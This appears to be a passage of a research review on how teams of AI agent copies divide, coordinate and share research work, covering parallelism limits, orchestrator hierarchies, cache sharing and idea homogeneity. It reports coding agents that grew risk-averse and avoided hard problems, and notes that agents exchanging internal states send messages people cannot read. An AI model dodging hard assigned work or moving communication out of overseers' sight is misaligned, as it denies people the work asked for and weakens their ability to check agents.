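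Zarov and colleagues found another sign that large teams of copies are suited to more than work with a fixed plan. They compared tasks that have a fixed specification with open-ended tasks, in which many strategies can work. According to their fitted curves, going from one specialist to eight multiplied the amount of code a team wrote by about 1.9 on the fixed tasks and 3.9 on the open-ended ones. More code isn't necessarily better code, and having many workable strategies doesn't make a task open-ended research. But if extra copies were useful only for carrying out a detailed plan, output should have grown more on the fixed tasks.

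### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell argues that there is a limit to how fast research can progress, however many researchers are added. Most economic models of automated research assume no such limit, even if each added researcher contributes less than the last. But no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

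In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs (such as researchers and computing power) or the technology for using them in parallel. In a simplified form,

effective research = min(research inputs, the amount the technology can use at once)

If a laboratory has 10,000 copies and its tools can make good use of only 2,000 at a time, the other 8,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example of such a tool. How fast AI research would accelerate after automation then depends on how quickly these tools improve. Trammell considers three cases, assuming that the conventional models would predict an explosion in the speed of progress:

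- If the tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the explosion happens as those models predict.
- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, it still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The limit comes partly from experiments whose steps must happen in order, such as the stages of a training run, which more copies can't shorten. It also comes from researchers' need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Splitting the copies into isolated teams would reduce the number of messages but wouldn't prevent duplicated work, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

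Trammell expects copies to be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because a new copy can start with everything an existing one has learned. Copies can also exchange code, complete experiment records and other machine-readable output. In *ENPIRE* (2026), for example, agents that each controlled a robot started from the same training code and copied one another's successful methods through the code-sharing system Git. With more agents and robots, they found a good method much sooner. Automation could therefore produce a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but a fast-growing population of copies might soon reach the new limit.

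To find the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could then see how many agents it takes before they begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that number rises with better tools. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the limits of working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a project goes on.

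Existing results only hint at what such an experiment would show. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did no better than one on a similar training task, although they did better on three other tasks. The four agents did not communicate, so messages can't have held them back. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that the best team size for AI research varies by task and depends partly on how many distinct directions are worth exploring.

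*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how well AI research agents do based on how many there are and how long they have. The formula can't settle the matter because it assumes diminishing returns. It also assumes that enough agents would get a perfect score in any length of time, which is the claim Trammell disputes.

The proposed experiment measures speed. To provide evidence about disruption, it would also have to compare one large team with the same number of agents split into separate teams, and record how much their methods differed.

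### Cheap coordination and larger teams

Copies save the most time on bringing members up to date. A new copy can read the project's files in minutes, and a laboratory can give a thousand copies a new plan with a single message. Large human teams may stick to an outdated plan partly because changing it means retraining people, renegotiating who does what and explaining the change to funders. Copies have much less reason to stick to an outdated plan. In the *Agensh* experiment, agents that had agreed on a procedure for merging their work revised it when it failed.

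Copies still have other coordination problems. They have to wait for earlier steps, avoid conflicting changes and read their teammates' messages, which can leave out details that turn out to matter. They may duplicate more work than people do because they tend to have the same ideas. An orchestrator can change the plan with almost no effort, but it first has to learn that something is wrong, and the sepsis teams show that an agent may see a problem and do nothing.

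The expense and trouble of running a human team limit its size. Copies would be easier and less expensive to coordinate, which would probably encourage laboratories to build larger teams. Speed would also encourage them to use teams. In Zarov and colleagues' comparison, teams of copies scored about the same as eight separate attempts with a selector, but the researchers estimated that the teams took a little over half as long. A laboratory racing its competitors would choose the team even though its answers were no better. On tasks with a clear target, the laboratory could use scores to justify that choice, but it might not learn for years that separate teams would have found something unexpected.

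Coordination cost is therefore a weaker reason to expect cautious work from a large team of copies than from a large team of people. But coordination cost also helps keep human teams small, which protects research from the other disadvantages of size. If a team of copies tends to settle on one research direction, making it easy to coordinate 10,000 of them as a single team removes a practical obstacle to having all 10,000 pursue the same direction.

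## Flat and hierarchical teams: shared leadership and orchestrators

When a large human team pursues a single direction, a few leaders usually choose it. If this is why large teams do less disruptive work, sharing leadership more widely should make their work more disruptive, even if the teams stay the same size.

### How Xu, Wu and Evans measured leadership

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, tested this on human scientists. They began with 89,575 statements from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which the authors reported who had done what. Certain activities tended to go together, in that the same people did them. One group consisted of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing, which the researchers called leading roles. The rest were supporting roles, such as collecting data, performing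 experiments or commenting on drafts. The *L-ratio* is the share of authors with a leading role:

L-ratio = lead authors / all authors

The share of a paper's authors who lead runs from 1/*n*, when only one of *n* does, to 1, when all do. The average was 0.38 in *Nature* and *Science*, 0.43 in *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 in *PNAS*.

Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each author's role from other records, including whether the person was the first author, how long their career had been, and how many of the paper's references they had cited before. About 79% of the authors it labeled as leaders were leaders, and it identified about 79% of all the leaders. The researchers then added team size and the unevenness of the authors' contributions to estimate the L-ratio. The estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported values, so they captured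 about 44% of the variation. The researchers applied this model to 16.4 million papers.

Hierarchical teams, those with a low L-ratio, were less likely to write papers that combined topics in unusual ways. Their papers were more developmental and received more citations in the first ten years but fewer after twenty. These patterns held when the researchers compared papers by the same person and controlled for team size. A companion paper, *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (2022), suggests that giving a supporting author a leading role may increase novelty more than changing the number of authors does.

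This evidence is weaker than the sample of 16.4 million papers might suggest. The model predicts roles partly from seniority, so a team it labels hierarchical may just be one professor and several students. The kind of project could also determine the team's structure, since a project with a clear plan is easier to manage from the top. Xu and colleagues also do not list the number of references in a paper among their controls, although that number distorts the disruption index.

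Their novelty measure avoids that last problem because it uses a paper's topics rather than its citations. But it doesn't measure disruption, and *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that among 41 million papers, those with more unusual combinations of ideas tended to be less disruptive.

The estimated roles also fit poorly with reported ones. In *Not Just Large*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 150,817 papers in *PNAS* and the PLOS journals whose authors had stated their roles. Outside China, Japan and South Korea, about 21% of the papers had an L-ratio below 0.5, and teams were becoming flatter. Xu and colleagues had estimated that 70% of papers across science fell below 0.5 in 2015, and that teams were becoming more hierarchical. That gap is very large, even for samples from different journals.

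### Sharing ideas and sharing management

The direction of the result may depend on what counts as leading. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, counted as leaders only authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". For one paper in their data, on how a wandering spider finds its way home at night, one of the three authors conceived the study and all three helped write it. Its L-ratio is therefore 1 by Xu and colleagues' definition but 1/3 by this narrower one.

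Zhao and colleagues found that, in 141,550 papers from PLOS journals, teams in which a larger share of members conceived the study were less disruptive. Their linear estimate, adjusted for team size, field and other factors, implies that a ten-person team in which everyone conceived the study would rank about five percentile points below a team in which only one person did. Their evidence is better than Xu and colleagues' in that they used reported roles and controlled for the number of references, but they did not compare the same person in different teams.

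Both results could be right. A person who designs a study alone doesn't have to persuade anyone that an odd idea is worth trying, which may be how some disruptive projects start. Having more people interpret and write up the results may then help a team notice what the designer did not expect. If so, a laboratory would want few people choosing each research direction but many interpreting the results.

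### Inside an orchestrator-worker system

Many AI systems give both of these tasks to one agent. Anthropic described one such system, its Research tool, in June 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes the description at length in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*. The tool works roughly as follows.

1. A lead agent, the orchestrator, plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan to a memory, because its context holds only 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be cut off.
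2. It starts three to five workers at once and gives each an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
3. Each worker searches in its own context and uses what it has found to decide where to look next.
4. The workers condense their findings and send them to the lead agent, which combines them.
5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a separate agent handles the citations.

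On Anthropic's own test, this arrangement did 90.2% better than a single agent. It did best on questions that split into many separate searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. But answering such questions means gathering facts, and work that splits so neatly is unlikely to take an unexpected direction.

A newer system, *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026), gives its workers much more freedom. A "Shepherd" agent directs "Search Agents" that try to improve a program. It starts each worker from either the original program or an earlier worker's version. The worker then thinks of an idea, writes the code, tests it and leaves a short summary. Some workers start with an empty context so that earlier attempts don't influence them, while others inherit the full history of the attempt they are refining. Workers see only the line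 of attempts that led to their own starting point, while the Shepherd sees summaries and scores from all of them and decides where the next ones start.

### What an L-ratio of 0.1 means among copies

An orchestrator with nine workers has an L-ratio of 0.1, far below the human averages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 workers and K2.6 up to 300. With one orchestrator and the maximum number of workers, their L-ratios would be about 0.01 and 0.003.

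These numbers assume that only the orchestrator leads. In *SwarmResearch* the workers come up with the ideas, so a team of nine workers and a Shepherd would score 0.9 if leading means conceiving the work. If leading also includes supervising, as it does for Xu and colleagues, the team would score 1, the same as a team with no hierarchy.

Even when the L-ratio is clear, it measures something different among copies. Human leaders tend to have longer careers and more citations than their supporting members, who may defer to them out of respect or fear. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent was also a stronger model (Claude Opus 4) than the workers (Claude Sonnet 4). But in a team of copies, the orchestrator is no more able or experienced than the workers, and would become a worker if someone swapped their instructions. A copy may still defer if prompted to, as the collaborators did in Chen and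 colleagues' groups with a leader.

The remaining difference is what each copy has in its context. The orchestrator frames the problem, so a worker told to find a faster version of a method may never consider whether the method is needed. The orchestrator also decides which results the team follows up.

This second kind of control gets stronger as the team grows. Suppose an orchestrator has a context of 200,000 tokens, all used for reading reports. Nine workers can send about 22,000 tokens each, which is enough for a detailed paper. A hundred workers can send 2,000 each, and 10,000 workers can send 20 each, or about one sentence. A worker limited to one sentence has no room to mention a strange pattern it noticed along the way. A longer context or layers of managers would help, but every layer has to condense the reports again. The hierarchy explanation therefore still applies to copies because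 of this limit on what the orchestrator can read, even though the part about seniority doesn't.

### Flat and hierarchical teams of language models

The most direct comparison so far is *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* by Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025). Their flat teams had three, five or seven agents. The agents answered a question separately, read one another's answers, revised their own over two to four rounds and then voted. The hierarchical teams had either a leader and three subordinates or a leader, two managers and four subordinates. The leader told each agent how to approach the question, for instance by looking for counterexamples, then chose the final answer and could overrule the majority.

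The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models they tested.

| Questions | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 75 | 65 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 63 | 54 |
| Social situations | 56 | 46 |
| Spotting implicit hate speech | 42 | 39 |

Flat teams did better in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The difference was statistically significant for only the first two tasks. The paper's figures are also not entirely consistent. For example, its accuracy scores imply a gap of more than nine points on social situations, while its significance test gives 0.9.

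The result also has limited relevance to research, because a short question with one right answer offers a leader nothing useful to divide up. The flat teams voted while the hierarchical teams relied on one agent's choice, so the gap may come from voting rather than equality. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and may have made poor leaders. Virk and colleagues found that even the much newer MiniMax-M2.5 struggled with a simplified version of the Shepherd's job. The questions date from before 2021, so the models' training data may have included some of them.

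On long projects, flat teams of agents can have the faults that people usually blame on hierarchy. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor first gave its coding agents equal status and let them claim tasks from a shared file. The agents became risk-averse, making small, safe changes and avoiding the hard problems. Cursor then separated planners, which explored the code and created tasks, from workers, which completed them. Hundreds of agents could then work on one project, and they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. This is a company's uncontrolled account of its own product, but it counts against the idea that hierarchy always makes agents timid.

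Virk and colleagues report something similar about *CORAL* (2026), a system with no orchestrator in which agents share a memory of everything they have tried. Four *CORAL* agents found solutions that a single agent missed even when given four times the computing power. But Virk and colleagues say the agents tend to converge because, when one finds a better solution, the others see it and drop their own directions to improve it. *SwarmResearch* beat *CORAL* on ten of 15 optimization tasks, tied on two and lost on three, with one run of each system per task. Its typical attempt also changed 3.2 times as many lines of code, a rough sign that it was trying new approaches, not just adjusting old ones.

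The system with a hierarchy explored more widely than the flat one, apparently because its workers couldn't see what the others were doing. What each agent can see may matter more than whether one agent directs the others. An orchestrator can hide workers' progress from one another, which equal agents with a shared memory can't easily do.

### What a central agent catches and what it discards

A central agent can also stop mistakes from spreading, as the orchestrators did to some extent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But it can also reject an odd idea that would have worked, since such an idea may look like a mistake at first.

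Suppose workers send an orchestrator 100 proposals. Ninety are flawed, nine are sound but routine, and one is a strange idea that would lead to a breakthrough. The orchestrator rejects 90% of the flawed proposals and none of the routine ones, but has an 80% chance of rejecting the strange one. The laboratory now runs about 18 experiments instead of 100. The share of experiments that produce a sound routine result rises from 9% to about 49%, so the orchestrator seems to be doing an excellent job. But the expected number of breakthroughs per experiment barely changes, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 91, and the laboratory will probably miss the only breakthrough available.

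It is hard to say how often real orchestrators do this, because nobody knows what a discarded idea would have led to. Questions with known answers are a partial substitute, where a correct answer that few agents give stands in for a good but unpopular idea. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 2,450 medical questions to committees of five agents, which answered, read one another's reasoning and revised. A final judge then read everything and chose an answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one agent had the right one, the committee still reported that wrong answer 73% of the time.

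A judge did better than a majority vote when the agents hadn't talked first. Ji and colleagues compared the two as ways to choose among eight independent answers. The majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's favorite was right 69.0% of the time. The judge had an advantage even on questions where fewer than an eighth of the model's answers were right. A central judge is therefore better than a vote for a laboratory worried about losing unpopular ideas.

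However, the judge was least reliable where the laboratory would need it most. For the rarest correct answers, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The judge still did worse on questions the model rarely got right even when every set contained two right and six wrong answers, so being outnumbered wasn't the main problem. On hard questions, the wrong arguments were probably just as convincing as the right ones.

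Judging research ideas is even harder because there are no known correct answers to check against. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that language models tend to rate machine-learning ideas as moderately novel, even when the models' reasoning resembles that of human experts. An orchestrator with this tendency would have trouble telling a very original proposal from an ordinary one. Its verdict might also depend on incidental details. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a judge compared pairs of ideas, and changes such as telling it that reviewers had found one of the two novel reversed its verdict on more than half of the pairs.

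Models can be too lenient as well. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), nine models reviewed machine-learning and other papers, and typically scored them three to five points out of ten higher than people did. The models' errors were largest for the papers that human reviewers rated worst. An orchestrator this lenient would discard few odd ideas, but it would also let most bad ones through.

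Surprising ideas may need more than one judge. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measured how poorly language models predicted the text of over two million papers. Outside the humanities, the more surprising papers got more varied ratings from human reviewers and showed more signs of lasting influence. When opinions vary this much, an idea that one team leader rejects may appeal to another, but a single orchestrator would be the idea's only judge.

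The best evidence about a working orchestrator comes from Virk and colleagues' Shepherd. By default, the Shepherd kept a few approaches open at first, then moved its workers onto the leading one. It also tended to tell them exactly which ideas to try. The researchers found that forbidding this helped keep the ideas varied, but they give no figures for the improvement. Even with detailed instructions, the Shepherd was not very good at steering workers without giving them ideas.

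One of their experiments suggests that narrowing early can miss large gains. The task was to speed up a language model that uses speculative decoding, in which a larger model checks text drafted with little computation. After many workers had refined other approaches, the 23rd to finish went back to the original program and tried processing several texts at once, which gave the largest gain. The final program was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.26 times for *CORAL* and 1.80 times for a single long-running agent, neither of which tried processing texts together. If the Shepherd had put every worker on the leading approach by then, it would probably have missed this gain too. But processing texts together was already a standard technique, and the ideas that seemed new performed poorly.

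The Shepherd could risk that late attempt partly because a program could score the result. Each worker tests its own idea before the Shepherd judges it, so an idea that sounds foolish can still earn a good score. This protection is weaker when a test takes a lot of time or computing power, as a long training run does, because someone has to choose which ideas to test from their descriptions. A laboratory could estimate how many good ideas its orchestrator rejects by testing a random sample of the rejected proposals. If some of them succeeded, the laboratory would know that the orchestrator was too strict.

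## Passing on unwritten ideas: remote teams and separate contexts

An orchestrator that judges ideas from their descriptions can reject a good one because nobody has found the right words for it yet. People who work closely together may still be able to pass such an idea on, along with other *tacit knowledge* such as a feel for when an experiment is going wrong. Only a few people can work that closely, so if new ideas depend on tacit knowledge, small teams in one place should have an advantage.

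### Onsite and remote teams of scientists

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) tested part of this in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2023. The researchers measured a team's distance as the average distance between its members' cities. A team was onsite if all its members were in one city, so a collaboration between two universities in Pittsburgh had a distance of zero, whether or not the members ever met. They counted any paper or patent with a disruption index above zero as disruptive.

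| Share with a positive disruption index | Onsite | More than 600 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, no controls | 28% | 22% |
| Papers, with controls | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Patents, no controls | 67% | 55% |
| Patents, with controls | 58.2% | 56.5% |

Most of the gap between remote and onsite teams disappears after controls that include field, period, team size and career age, and that compare each person's work with their other work. For patents, comparing inventors with themselves shrank the gap from 5.8 percentage points to 0.5, which suggests that less disruptive inventors were more likely to work remotely. For papers, remote work was associated with a drop of 0.9 points after all the controls, less than the 1.5 points associated with each added team member.

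The controls don't include the number of references, so part of the remaining gap could come from the flaw that Huang and Xie describe in the index. On a measure that doesn't use citations, remote teams introduced a new scientific concept in 0.32% of their papers, compared with 0.40% for onsite teams. But this comparison appears to be unadjusted, so the difference might shrink with controls as much as the others did.

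In an earlier study using the same index, *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) followed groups of authors who started at one institution and kept publishing together after at least one had moved to another. The move lowered a group's chance of producing research in the top 10% of disruption scores by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%. But in the 2010s the loss faded and even became a gain. Chen, Frey and Presidente attribute this to video calls, chat and shared documents, and found that distance mattered less where the separated members had better broadband. Lin, Frey and Wu also found a smaller loss for papers after 2000 (0.8 points, compared with 1.3 before), but the loss for patents did not shrink.

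If better tools can remove the disadvantage, part of the problem was probably the effort of communicating at a distance rather than ideas that couldn't be communicated, although a video call conveys more than words.

### Who conceives the research

Lin, Frey and Wu also examined what team members did, using the same contribution statements as Xu and colleagues. Among 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams, the chance of helping to conceive the research was 63% in onsite teams and 51% in remote ones. Adjusting for field, period and team size reduced the gap to 5.4 percentage points. Pairs who had worked together both onsite and remotely were also less likely to conceive a study jointly when they were apart.

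The researchers infer that an early idea is tacit, so people need to be together to develop it. Once the idea is clear enough to write down, distant colleagues can divide up the technical work. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure tacit knowledge, and the division of tasks only partly fits the theory. Analyzing data, which the researchers class as technical, also became less common in remote teams (58% to 50%), and performing experiments hardly changed (42% to 43%).

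Another explanation is that a scientist who already has an idea may look for a distant specialist to run one experiment. Status also seems to matter. In remote teams, two authors with equally many citations conceived the research together 33% of the time, but only 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, the figure was about 34% regardless of the difference in citations. A famous professor may be less likely to ask a distant junior colleague for ideas, which would not happen among copies.

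Working in one place can also help by leading to chance meetings. Chen, Frey and Presidente give the example of Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who met while taking turns at a photocopier and whose work made mRNA vaccines possible. They had to be in the same building to meet this way, but the meeting didn't depend on knowledge that couldn't be written down.

### Forking a copy

Copies of an AI researcher start with much of what people learn from close colleagues. If training has taught a model to recognize a faulty experiment, every copy can recognize one. But what a copy has learned on its current project is in its own context.

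A program can duplicate a context exactly. As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, for each token at each of its layers, and stores them in a *key-value cache*. When it writes, it uses this cache instead of rereading the text. Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, therefore describe the cache as an agent's accumulated internal state. According to *KVMARK* (2026), a second copy that receives the cache can continue the work as if it had done all of it itself. This is called *forking*. A laboratory could fork one copy into a thousand, and each would start with the details of every experiment the first had run.

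The second copy could instead read the complete text. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that receiving another agent's cache is equivalent to receiving everything it represents as direct input. So an ordinary copy has no project knowledge that is tacit in the strict sense. Everything it has learned about the project came from text it read or wrote, and another copy with the same text would be in essentially the same state. No record of a human scientist's years in a laboratory would put a reader in the same position as the scientist.

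### Why merging is harder

The contexts of forked copies diverge, and merging them is harder than forking. Suppose a laboratory forks a copy with 200,000 tokens of context into a thousand copies, and each adds 50,000 tokens of its own work. Counting the shared context once, the copies hold 50.2 million tokens in total, far too many to fit in a context window of a few hundred thousand.

Even a small merge differs from doing all the work in one session. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a way to join two agents' caches end to end if both agents use the same model and a program renumbers the token positions. But each agent computed its cache without seeing the other's material, so if one copy's result changes the meaning of another's, the joined cache won't reflect that until the model works out the new meaning.

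Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, tested how well one copy of a small model can use another copy's cache. They gave the first copy a passage with the answer to a question blanked out, and gave the second copy the full passage. The first copy answered 18% of questions correctly on its own, compared with 66.5% when it read the full passage itself. After a little training to use the second copy's cache alongside its own, it did about as well as if it had read the full passage.

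Replacing the correct keys in a cache with very similar ones that the same model had produced while reading other texts reduced accuracy to zero. Even mixing the correct keys half and half with similar ones reduced it to 2% or less. This suggests that a laboratory can put two copies' states side by side but can't average them into one.

Further training comes closest to truly merging what separate copies know. Human scientists usually publish what worked, whereas AI researchers automatically log every failed attempt too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) suggests using such logs to train later agents. A developer could train a model on the records of a thousand copies, and every later copy would then have whatever the model learned from them. People have no comparable way to combine what they learned over a thousand careers. But training takes time, doesn't help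 copies that are already running, and benefits later teams of every size equally.

### What a summary leaves out

Agents mostly pass on their work by writing reports. An agent that reads 500,000 tokens and writes a 2,000-token report passes on 0.4% of the volume. That exaggerates the loss, because much of what the agent read may be irrelevant. But the agent has to decide what is relevant before anyone knows what the reader will need.

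Alabdulkareem and colleagues measured this loss. One model read a document, and a second model, which hadn't seen the document, had to answer a question about it. The second model received either a summary written by the first or the first model's cache, which a program had translated into a form the second could use and compressed to about the size of the summary. With a small Qwen model as sender and a Llama model as receiver, the average score over seven sets of questions was 42.9 with summaries and 57.8 with caches.

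The caches scored 18.9 points higher than the summaries when the summaries were about a sixteenth as long as the documents, and 10.7 points higher when they were more than a quarter as long. The short summaries had evidently left out details needed to answer the questions. But looking up an answer in a document is much easier than having a research idea, so the experiment doesn't show how many ideas such losses would prevent.

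### Exchanging internal states

Copies of one model are the easiest case for this kind of exchange. They can use one another's caches directly, while different models generally need translation, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). Alabdulkareem and colleagues had to train a separate translator for each sender-receiver pair, so ten models would need 90 of them. Deng and colleagues tried to share caches between model families without a translator fitted to the particular sender, and every attempt failed.

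Zou and colleagues built teams whose members all ran on the same model and passed on their caches instead of text. One arrangement had a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and only the solver wrote text. Across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than in the comparison systems. The teams produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and worked about four times as fast. But on one set of easy science questions, a team that used caches scored slightly lower than a team that used text, at 98.8% compared with 99.1%.

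Some of the improvement may not come from communication. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that exchanging internal states raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. When they replaced the message about each problem with one about a different problem, 8.3 of those points remained. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on what the other agent had worked out about the problem. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Wenzel in which exchanging internal states worked as well as exchanging text but never better.

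Speed is the most consistent benefit. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 methods, concludes that exchanging internal states works best when agents use compatible models, work closely together and need to be fast. The main drawback is that people can't read the messages, which makes it harder to find mistakes or check what the agents are doing. Cache size seems to matter less than one might expect. Zhang and Emu mention earlier work in which compressed caches did as well as full ones, or better, on several tests, and *KVMARK* reports that one such method keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions.

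### Forums and shared records

A laboratory can also keep everything its copies write and let the others search it. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a forum and a shared store of code while they worked on how to train a strong AI model with supervision from a weaker one. In preliminary tests, they compared three ways of sharing findings. In two, the agents queried a central database and tended to search it by keyword. The third put a copy of all the findings in each agent's workspace, and it worked best. It let agents come across findings they wouldn't have known to search for.

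This resembles one benefit of sharing an office, where people overhear things they would never have asked about. Large groups of copies can have this benefit too, since a program can send the same files to nine agents or nine thousand, although each agent still needs time to read them.

Shared records can also prevent repetition. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) compared research agents that had a common archive and a directory of one another with agents that had neither. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, and these agents increasingly concentrated on a few genes. The connected agents' top 25 findings contained no duplicates, and experts rated their findings more novel and higher in quality.

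That seems to contradict Virk and colleagues, who say that agents with a shared memory tend to converge on the best solution found so far. Both can be true, because a record of what others have tried helps an agent avoid repeating it, while a ranking of what has worked best encourages every agent to copy the leader. *Agora* (2026), a shared record for research agents, recommends neglected lines of work alongside the leading results, which is meant to help agents avoid repeating work without all copying the leader.

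What goes into the record also matters. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) presents a public platform where agents can find failed attempts and partial insights as well as solutions. In *AReaL-RSI*, an entry separates the result from its interpretation and gives the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and links to the underlying records. The links are especially useful because a copy that doubts a summary can go back to the experiment. In *Organon* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote its lessons and supplied them to every worker. It consulted its memory more widely as it found duplicated work.

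### Few long contexts or many short ones

For copies, the counterpart of tacit knowledge is the detail in a long context that a summary omits, often because nobody yet knows it will matter. A copy that has watched forty experiments fail may report only that the method doesn't work, while its context still contains an odd result from the twelfth experiment that would suggest a better method. Unlike a person's tacit knowledge, this detail exists in writing, so the laboratory can pass it on in full, although it can't give every copy the details of all the others' work.

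A calculation shows why this matters for team size. Suppose an idea requires connecting two facts in a million tokens of material. One copy that reads it all has both facts. If ten copies each read a different tenth, and the facts are equally likely to be anywhere, there is a 10% chance that the same copy reads both. Suppose also that each fact has a 10% chance of getting into a report. The table shows the chance that at least one copy ends up with both facts.

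| | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Only an orchestrator reads the reports | 11% | 2% |
| Every copy reads every report | 27% | 20% |

The second arrangement does better because a copy that has already read one of the facts only needs a report to include the other. In both arrangements, dividing the material among more copies makes the connection less likely.

So a few copies with long contexts should be better than many with short ones at coming up with ideas that depend on connecting scattered details. The team can still be large. Human closeness is hard to extend beyond a few people, but a laboratory could have one copy read the million tokens, if its context is long enough, and then fork it into a hundred copies that would all have both facts. Size is a disadvantage when the material is divided among the copies, so the disadvantage returns when the forked copies go on to do different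 work.

Long contexts also have drawbacks. Alabdulkareem and colleagues found that a Llama model needed 140 times as much computation to read 64 times as much text. They also warn that irrelevant material can make an agent perform worse. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, the best results on all four tasks came from teams of four agents that shared their progress but also forgot some of what they had accumulated. These teams beat the strongest alternative by 1.9% to 15%. A long memory may help a copy connect two facts but also keep it working on an approach it should abandon.

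Forking also makes copies more alike, because they start with the same context. At first, only chance or new instructions can lead them to different ideas.

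## Shared weights: why separate copies propose similar ideas

Copies can have the same ideas without sharing a context or exchanging messages, because the same weights produce every copy's ideas. Suppose a laboratory gives 10,000 copies the same research question and keeps them apart. If the model proposes a certain idea 40% of the time, about 4,000 copies will propose it.

Human researchers also propose similar ideas, but their different training and wish for credit lead them to more varied ones. Shared weights have no close human counterpart and aren't among the five explanations for the small-team effect. They make the copies' ideas similar just as much when the copies work in small teams.

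### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They chose 100 of these to test more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, with settings that allowed a good deal of randomness. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and identical texts scored 1.

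In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

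These figures exaggerate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found almost the same average similarity (0.805) in 15 newer models, but they object to the comparison with answers to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

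Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers, 604 mentioned a river, and the other comparisons were spread over many ideas. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. People might also choose rivers just as often, since the metaphor is ancient. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most participants had used AI.

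*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) provides a better human comparison. Students and GPT-4 proposed new products for college students. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 among GPT-4's. When a model rewrote all the ideas in one style, at least 80% of the gap remained, so the difference was mainly in content. Most of the later models tested, the newest from February 2025, produced more varied ideas than GPT-4, but none matched the students.

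One of their experiments comes close to the case of isolated copies. GPT-4o wrote its ideas either in long lists or in separate sessions that produced one idea each. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity, was 0.68 for the lists, 0.45 for the separate sessions, and 0.77 for the students. A model writing a list has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid repeating them, which separate copies can't do.

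### Repeated research ideas

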